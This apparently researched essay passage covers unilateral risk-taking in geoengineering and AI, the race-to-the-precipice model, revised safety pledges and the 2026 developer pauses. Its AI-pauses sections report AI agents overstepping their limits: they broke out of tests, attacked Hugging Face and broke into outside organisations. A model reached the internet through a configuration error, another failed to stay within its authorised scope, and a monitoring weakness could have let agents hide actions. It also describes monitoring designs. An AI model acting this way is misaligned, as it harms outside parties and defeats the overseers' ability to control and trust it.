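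Harvard scientists spent years planning SCoPEx, a small outdoor experiment in which a balloon would eventually have released up to two kilograms of chalk dust. The first flight, planned for northern Sweden in 2021, was to test only the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected, and an independent committee advised the team to consult the public first. Harvard called off the flight, and in 2024 it ended the project. Marcus's *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* describes a test in California that sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier and also stopped in 2024, after residents complained that nobody had consulted them.

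In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without consulting anyone, and the company began selling "cooling credits" to people wanting to offset their emissions. It reported raising about $750,000 from venture investors that year. After Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, the company moved its launches to the United States. Its releases are much too small to measurably affect the climate. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported in December that the company had 13 months of cash left.

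Stardust Solutions has far more money and has been more careful. Three Israeli physicists, two of whom had done nuclear physics for their government, founded it in 2023. It has raised $75 million, including $60 million in October 2025. SRM360, a nonprofit information site about solar geoengineering, ranks Stardust's investors first on its list of funders, above every government and charity. The British government is second, with $64.2 million, and the American government is fifth, with $26.5 million. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Stardust revealed that its particles were made of silica, in six studies it planned to submit for peer review. Stardust had also planned a test for as early as April, in which aircraft would take in stratospheric air and expose it to the particles on board, releasing essentially none.

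Stardust Solutions' chief executive has promised not to deploy its technology until governments authorise it, according to Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*. This is a much stricter limit than any that Make Sunsets accepted. However, Stardust expects governments to be its customers, so it will probably make little money unless they decide to dim the sun, which gives it a reason to persuade them to do so. According to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026), critics including Douglas MacMartin, a researcher at Cornell University, think that Stardust is moving too fast and that a for-profit company should not develop this technology at all.

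Governments have responded in different ways, and mostly to small releases or to rumours.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Parties to the UN biodiversity convention | Adopted a de facto moratorium on large-scale use, which does not explicitly forbid small commercial research |
| 2019 and 2024 | UN Environment Assembly | Considered a resolution each time and adopted neither |
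| 2023 | Mexico | Announced a ban after Make Sunsets' launches |
| 2024 and 2025 | Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida | Passed bans |
| 2025 | US Environmental Protection Agency | Demanded information from Make Sunsets |
| 2026 | Legislators in 29 American states | Introduced 70 bills to ban or restrict the work, of which one passed |

The United States has never joined the biodiversity convention. The count of state bills comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*, which blames many of them on the false belief that aircraft trails are secret chemical sprays. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes two former officials who say American and European policymakers are privately considering the technology. A Ghanaian researcher at the same workshop thought deployment could begin within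 a week or so if President Trump wanted it. If she is even roughly right, the gap in the rules matters more for a powerful government than for a start-up.

Cost also suggests that a start-up can design a solar geoengineering system but probably needs a state to run it. AEI's *The Promise of Geoengineering* quotes an estimate that avoiding one degree of warming would cost $18 billion a year, beyond the reach of individuals, small states and other potential rogue actors. All the money Stardust has raised would pay for about a day and a half of such a programme. At least one critic disputes the estimate, but *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, also finds that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the world's temperature. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so the operator would have to keep flying where every air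 force could see it.

### Why one exception may be enough

Suppose several laboratories could release a new organism that would do more harm than good. Each wants to benefit everybody and makes its own estimate of the consequences. Most correctly decide against it, but the organism is released if even one goes ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that in such situations the step will be taken more often than is best, even if everyone has good motives. Fermi guarded against this in 1939 when he accepted his colleagues' decision not to publish on chain reactions.

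Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the group that goes ahead to the winner of an auction, who valued the item more than any other bidder did and so probably paid too much (the "winner's curse").

The probabilities are easy to calculate. If each group has a chance *p* of wrongly going ahead, and the groups decide independently, then the chance that at least one of *n* groups does so is

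1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If five groups each have a 5% chance of going ahead, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

| Able groups | If each has a 5% chance of going ahead wrongly | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

As the number of groups grows, the world can become much less safe even if each group is as cautious as before. With 20 groups, each would have to cut its chance of error from 5% to about 0.26% to keep the chance that at least one of them errs at 5%.

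Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give weight to what the others would decide, for example by taking a vote. If five groups each had a 5% chance of error and followed the majority, at least three would have to be wrong at once, and the risk would fall from 23% to about 0.1%.

But voting would also block good ideas that most people misjudge. Suppose a step is beneficial and each of five groups has only a 20% chance of recognising this. If each group decides for itself, at least one will take the step 67% of the time, but a majority will approve it only 6% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and quotes a concession in the original paper that history does not clearly support its principle. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a good example. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert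 Edwards and Patrick Steptoe in 1971, partly on ethical grounds. They continued with private money, and the first child conceived by IVF was born in July 1978, followed by millions more.

The objection holds best when people can stop and learn from a mistake because it is small or reversible. The curse matters most where one attempt could do lasting harm to people who had no say in it, and the clearest case would be a gene-spliced organism that spread. Editing an embryo would mainly endanger the resulting child and its descendants, though it might also encourage imitators. Geoengineering by a private company is a poor example of the curse, because governments could stop the flights before they had much effect. They would have to act early, though, because stopping after decades of heavy use would bring back the suppressed warming within years.

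The formula also assumes that the groups' mistakes are independent. Laboratories that read the same papers will tend to make the same errors, so it is less likely that exactly one goes wrong and more likely that several do. If their judgements were identical, 20 groups would be no more likely to produce a mistake than one.

### How cheap expert labour from AI would change the numbers

Human-level AI could raise *n*, the number of able groups. In 1978 only a handful of teams could build an insulin gene, and it took skilled chemists months. Today anyone with a modest budget can order a gene of that length from a company. AI that does the work of skilled biologists and engineers might make the rest of such a project cheaper too. Origin Genomics is already testing gene editors it designed with AI's help. If *n* rose from five to 20 and each group stayed as careful as before, the chance of a wrong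 step in the example above would rise from 23% to 64%.

New groups might also be less careful than the old ones. In MIT Technology Review's *Climate activists with cheap balloons could create a DIY geoengineering nightmare*, the political scientist David Victor says that restraint in geoengineering becomes harder when there are more actors and when irresponsible ones can easily get the technology. But he doubts that private balloons are a realistic danger, since laws could deter most people in North America and Europe, and the people who devised the scenario calculate that it would take a hundred million balloons. AI advice cannot supply balloons, aircraft or embryos, so AI would increase the number of capable groups most in fields where expertise is the main thing they lack.

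AI could raise or lower *p*. A good AI adviser might talk a group out of a mistake, or refuse to help with it. But if most groups consulted the same system, their errors would no longer be independent, and a single flaw in that system could mislead them all.

Regulators and defenders would gain the same AI labour. The FDA could check safety data faster, and environmental agencies could look for unexplained particles in the stratosphere. In the example with 20 groups, a regulator would have to stop about three-quarters of the wrong attempts to bring the risk back down to 23%. That might be feasible where every group depends on the same few suppliers. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA already screen orders for the genes of dangerous germs, and AI could make that screening better and cheaper.

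Extra labour would help much less where the problem is a lack of authority or agreement. Congress bars the FDA from reviewing applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so adding AI reviewers would not help there. The UN Environment Assembly failed to pass its two resolutions because governments disagreed about what to do, and more analysts would not have settled that. A start-up can hire AI workers as soon as it can pay for them, and in most countries it needs nobody's permission to begin.

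## How AI developers' attitudes to risk have changed, from ChatGPT to the pauses of 2026

In geoengineering and embryo editing, start-ups went ahead while most established bodies held back. But when OpenAI, a San Francisco start-up backed by Microsoft, released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, Google gave up much of its caution within weeks. Over the next three years, the leading AI developers also loosened several of their written safety promises. Then, in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both stopped some of their own work because of safety concerns. Developers became less cautious and then more cautious within four years, which makes it easier to see what changes their attitudes to risk.

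### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google first showed its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021, but did not release it to the public. Like other systems of its kind, LaMDA could invent facts and produce offensive text. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release it. They left that year and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2022 Google let small groups of people try a restricted version of LaMDA.

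OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Soon afterwards, one of the most popular questions at a Google staff meeting was whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it already had its own language model, LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had similar capabilities but that a mistake would harm it more, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google (Newsio, 2022). Billions of people used its search engine, while ChatGPT had just passed a million users. According to CNBC, Dean said that Google had much more "reputational risk" and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Gizmodo (2022) took this to mean that Google had no plans to rush its models out.

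Google may also have waited to protect its advertising business. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements beside search results, and those advertisements brought in most of the company's revenue.

Google's position changed quickly. CNBC, which had seen internal documents, soon reported that Google was testing chatbot products and a new search page that could answer questions. In January 2023 the New York Times described a company presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up its internal ethics reviews. On 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Dean had been right about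 the reputational risk, but Google still opened Bard to the public on 21 March. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that employees at a staff meeting that month questioned Pichai about the bad demonstration and the plan for competing with Microsoft.

Google's models had not become much safer between December and March, but waiting to release them had become riskier. In 2022 Google resembled the contented organisation in the earlier table, which gambles only when success is nearly certain. ChatGPT made it more like the organisation that fears a rival will soon overtake it. In that example, the fear lowered the required chance of success from 90% to 50%. Google's apparent norm against releasing unreliable systems was probably partly a calculation about what it had to lose.

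Google's employees also show that staff do not always restrain their leaders. Some had raised ethical concerns about AI, but at these meetings many wanted to know why the company was behind.

### Promises and their revisions

Meanwhile governments were asking AI companies for promises. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to test models before release and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They did not promise to stop building anything. Sixteen companies from several countries went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set its own limits on the risk it would tolerate, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them.

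Compliance with the White House commitments seems to have been patchy. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki, gives the 16 companies that eventually joined an average score of 53%, ranging from 17% to 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on this measure. Such scores partly measure what companies disclose, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures private, so the true figure for security may be higher.

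Three companies later weakened promises of their own.

| Company | Earlier promise | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2018: no weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | February 2025: no list of excluded uses, but human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |
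| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or below | April 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | September 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own safety standards | February 2026: no general promise to pause; a pause would depend on having a significant lead over competitors |

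Google made the simplest change, replacing a fixed prohibition with a standard that it applies case by case. A weapon can comply with international law, so the new wording could allow work that the old wording prohibited.

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. Before lowering its requirements, it would confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. These conditions would make it embarrassing to use the clause opportunistically. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them, at a time when a competitor had just overtaken it.

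Anthropic's revision was the most striking, because the company had built much of its reputation on the original promise. It argued that a pause by one careful developer might leave less careful ones in the lead and make the world less safe. In exchange, it offered published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, says that Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down if every rival did the same, and calls this a promise the company would never have to keep.

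All three revisions made restraint more conditional, and two of them tied it to what competitors did. A company that refuses only to be the first to take a risk will take it once a competitor has. The promise not to use poison gas was also a promise not to go first, but the threat of retaliation backed it, and nobody threatens to punish the first AI company to lower its standards.

### The letter and the pauses

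Developers started to become more cautious in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Late that month, employees of the leading developers wrote in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing such work.

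In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures a day after publication and stressed that the signatories wanted preparations for a slowdown but were not yet calling for one. This allowed people with very different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

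Many of the signatories were leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that the industry might have to pace development so that society had time "to harden around these new capability levels".

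The companies then began to stop some of their work, or to admit that they already had. Two stages of training are relevant here. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, a model learns its basic abilities from enormous amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, often using tools such as a web browser or running its own code, and developers reward it for good results.

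| Date in 2026 | Company | What stopped | Length | Stated reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From late July | OpenAI | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | Resumed in stages; much work on the new model Astra was still on hold on 18 August | The Hugging Face incident |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The incident, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking |
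| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Several weeks | The need for more evidence of safe behaviour |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier RL environments | Several weeks for the RL work | Its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
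| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most detail about the summer pauses. The company used the time to isolate its research computers from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring, which had previously covered only the work it considered riskiest. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more elaborate automated investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that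 monitoring increases the computation needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%.

AI development did not halt altogether. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing its slowdown, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. That meant Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it, with safeguards, two days later. In the commentary *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared that summer to a motor race under a yellow flag, but pointed out that no formal agreement stopped the drivers from overtaking.

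On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The next pause, at OpenAI, was prompted by a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had teams of AI agents attack its repaired defences, and they found more flaws it had not known about. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents reached the live internet in these exercises, though none found an easy way to do so while evading the monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, but did not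 disclose this until 23 October.

The day before that disclosure, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI was soon back in the market after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. By 26 November, thezvi's *AI #196* was discussing the release of Astra 6.2.

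Anthropic's longest delay became widely known on 30 November, when Amodei published an essay that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as the second part of his September essay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment than it then had. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

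UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which would recover some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. A few hours after his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

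### A model of the race

Racing to build AI first can make each developer take risks that none of them would take alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

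A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is large, a weak team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and a rival's success would have cost the team *e*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The teams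 stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. No team wants a disaster, but each accepts a large risk of one because being more careful would probably make it lose.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with precautions *s*, the second team would have to reduce its own to just below *s* − Δ. Its chance of success would then be about *s* − Δ. Success is worth 1 to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore take precautions of up to Δ/*e* without being overtaken, or be completely safe if Δ/*e* is at least 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, it takes precautions of 0.2, and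 the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead allows precautions of 0.5.

There is also an intermediate case in which each team knows only its own capability. The table applies the three formulas to some examples.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
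| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody knows the right value of *μ* or *e*, so these percentages are not forecasts, but the direction of each effect is informative. Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a larger role for capability. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

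Less intuitively, risk in the model is lowest when teams don't know where they stand in the race, because they can't tell when cutting corners would benefit them. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy may interfere with building trust, which teams would need to make an agreement.

The model rests on several strong assumptions. There is one race with one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which would be equally bad for everybody. Teams know exactly how much each precaution improves safety. They cannot make binding agreements or learn from small accidents. No government intervenes, and each team acts as a single person, with no staff who might resist.

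### How well the model fits

Google's behaviour in 2022 and 2023 fits the model quite well. Google could be careful while it believed it had a comfortable lead, and it accepted more risk after ChatGPT showed that the lead was small or gone. However, the model cannot represent Dean's explanation. Dean was talking about a loss of trust that would hurt Google much more than a start-up, but in the model a disaster harms every team equally. If losses differed between teams, the model would predict that companies with little to lose take the first risks and that richer ones follow when they feel threatened, which is closer to what happened.

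The revised promises fit the model even better. OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its precautions after a rival does, which is how Armstrong and colleagues suggest teams might reach the equilibrium in practice. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 is nearly the formula Δ/*e* in words, since the company's willingness to pause depends on the size of its lead.

The pauses are much harder to explain, because the model predicts few precautions in a close race. Amodei described such a race, yet Anthropic delayed its next AI model by at least six weeks. OpenAI also stopped work while its rivals were close behind.

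OpenAI's pauses could fit the model if we drop the assumption that teams know how safe they are. Before July, OpenAI may have believed that its isolated test environments gave it a certain level of protection. The incident showed that they did not. A company in that position could spend two weeks on repairs just to restore the level of precaution it thought it already had, without becoming more averse to risk. This explanation fits Anthropic's delay less well, because Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard.

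The pauses may also have been too small to contradict the model. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still do in a year what previously took 92 weeks. A pause can set a company back relative to its competitors and still leave the industry moving much faster than before. The comparison is rough, since METR's estimate is uncertain and Anthropic never stopped completely.

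Enmity between the developers may also have fallen, meaning that each cares less about who wins. Their joint endorsement of a slower pace in September isn't clear evidence of this, because a chief executive who wants everyone to slow down may still want to finish first, and slowing down together would keep the companies in the same order.

The developers' plans also conflict with what the model implies about sharing information. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every company, and OpenAI has published figures on its pretraining progress and proposed them as a measure for pacing. In the model, such openness makes matters worse, because teams use what they learn only to race. But if companies can make agreements, openness also lets them check that the others are complying, and it is difficult to see how an agreement could last without it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic,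 tried to separate the two effects. He said the company had redacted parts of METR's report that detailed what was speeding up its research, partly because they might serve as a roadmap for others. METR could still publish how fast Anthropic was moving, although rivals might hurry in response.

Nobody has measured enmity or the value of cutting corners, so someone could choose numbers that make the model fit almost any of these episodes. The model is therefore less useful for explaining past events than for showing which facts would matter, such as the size of the lead and whether companies can check on each other.

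### Incidents, staff pressure or commercial room

Incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. The company stopped the affected kinds of work almost immediately after the Hugging Face attack and again after the failure in September. Both the incidents and the work it stopped involved models using tools, running code and reaching the internet. In a later statement on its research, OpenAI presented the summer pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work when the risk is unacceptable.

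The weakness of this kind of restraint is that it begins after a failure. Companies could contain the summer's serious incidents and learn from them, but they would have no such chance if the first clear failure were a catastrophe. Anthropic's delay in November matters because it seems to be the only one of these pauses that a company began without giving a recent failure as its reason. Even so, incidents may have influenced the decision, since Anthropic had dealt with its own that summer and had watched OpenAI's.

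The evidence that staff pressure led to the pauses is weaker than the number of signatures suggests. The letter and the first pauses came at nearly the same time, but in its announcement of 18 August OpenAI gave the attack and Astra's abilities as its reasons and did not mention the letter. The letter also wasn't a staff revolt, since many executives signed it. It may have helped more by making a pause safe to discuss. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the developer Thinking Machines, signed because the letter created "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A manager who privately favours a pause will find it easier to propose one after hundreds of colleagues have publicly supported the idea.

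OpenAI showed the limits of this influence in October, when it fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. The three said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues that new designs might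 make models harder to monitor. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but other employees now have a reason to be careful about discussing such worries with people outside the company.

Staff may have more influence through the labour market. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as writing that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This "race to the top", as Anthropic calls it, depends on companies competing to hire skilled people. thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that its best practices are still inadequate.

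The companies' commercial strength explains why they could afford to pause, but not why they wanted to. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.3 trillion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company in that position can survive six weeks without pretraining. But Google was much richer than OpenAI in 2022, and it still abandoned its caution. Whether waiting threatens a company's main business seems to matter more. Google feared for its search business, while Anthropic could keep selling the models it had already trained.

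Tech Trenches makes the sceptical case in detail. Anthropic had already told investors in a filing on 26 October that it would delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, and the filing listed the commercial cost of safety measures among the risks. The company released new versions of its models ten days before the listing. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day of the essay, though the post accepts that the essay may have had little to do with this, because an index that many funds follow was adding the shares at the close of trading. No outsider had seen the original timetable, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. The post's author still believes that the company really did postpone something, because a false statement in the filing would have carried legal risk. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought the delay was only part of the evidence,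 since Anthropic was also moving many researchers out of capabilities work. Moving researchers is harder to dismiss as publicity, because they are scarce and cannot do both jobs.

The companies may also have hoped to influence the law. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. If such a law passed, Anthropic would no longer fall behind its rivals by waiting, and its voluntary delay makes it a more credible advocate for the law. The delay could still be sincere, because a company that believes the race is dangerous has the same reason to wait as to want rules that bind its rivals.

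Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a shorter wait. After training a new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using it to help build more powerful successors. The model can still work on safety and security during that time, and Anthropic itself decides which projects count as such work, as Tech Trenches points out. The rule slows Anthropic fairly little while people still make the most important contributions to training, as METR found they do. If AI systems one day did the research ten times as fast, Anthropic would lose as much progress in those 14 days as it makes in 20 weeks at the present pace, and a rival that did not wait could gain that much ground.

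## New companies and state bodies formed around AI

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. By 2026 a pause at either company made news around the world. The organisations that matter most after human-level AI might likewise not exist yet. Entrepreneurs have been starting companies in expectation of such AI since 2010. Governments began creating bodies to deal with it only in 2023, and most of them still have little power.

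### Companies founded in expectation of human-level AI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, when few investors took the idea seriously. Legg already thought AI might wipe out humanity. Google bought the company in 2014, reportedly after promising to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's work out of weapons.

OpenAI began partly as a response to that purchase. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others started OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI, partly over how it handled safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's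 founders, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues. They promised to release nothing before a safe superintelligence, so that they would not have to compete over products.

Most of these founders started a new developer because they distrusted an existing one, much as some physicists worked on the atomic bomb because they feared a German one. The founders often acted out of caution, but they also added competitors, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually make a race more dangerous. Anthropic's answer is its "race to the top", but nobody has measured whether that outweighs the effect of adding another fast competitor.

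| Company | Founded | Early money | A sign of strategic relevance | Years taken | Main source of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Google reportedly paid £400 million for it | Its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 5 to 6 | Google |
| OpenAI | 2015 | $1 billion in pledges, of which donors paid about $135 million | ChatGPT, 2022 | 7 | Microsoft, and later several others |
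| Anthropic | 2021 | About $700 million by April 2022 | Claude 3 rivalled OpenAI's best model in 2024 | 3 | Amazon and Google |
| xAI | 2023 | About $12 billion by the end of 2024 | Grok 3 came close to the leading models in 2025 | 2 | Its own data centre, with Nvidia chips |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | $3 billion by April 2025 | None that outsiders could check | Unknown | Google |

Which signs to count is a matter of judgement. If GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, counted, OpenAI would have needed less than five years. The later companies still seem to have been quicker, probably because they could copy a method that worked and investors had seen it work.

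The table also leaves out companies that didn't last. Inflection AI, which Suleyman co-founded in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired him and most of his staff. An incumbent can sometimes pay to recover an opportunity it missed, as Google did in 2024 when it rehired Shazeer and De Freitas in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. They had left when Google would not release LaMDA.

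Well-known founders have since raised more money. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines in July 2025, about five months after announcing it. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos helps run, reportedly started that year with $6.2 billion to apply AI to engineering and manufacturing. In the spring of 2026, Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, each raised about $1 billion for companies that are trying alternatives to today's language models. These sums alone don't make the companies strategically relevant, since established developers spend more on computers in a few weeks.

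Several founders tried to build restraint into their company's structure. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and when the company began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped the first investors' profits at 100 times their stake. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but staff pressure overcame it because employees could leave for Microsoft, which had the computers they would need. OpenAI dropped its general cap on profits when it reorganised in 2025, though its nonprofit parent kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint directors.

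Anthropic set up a trust whose members hold no shares in the company but can choose a majority of its directors. The trust would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's board if employees, investors and suppliers of computing power all sided with the chief executive.

### When new firms displace old ones

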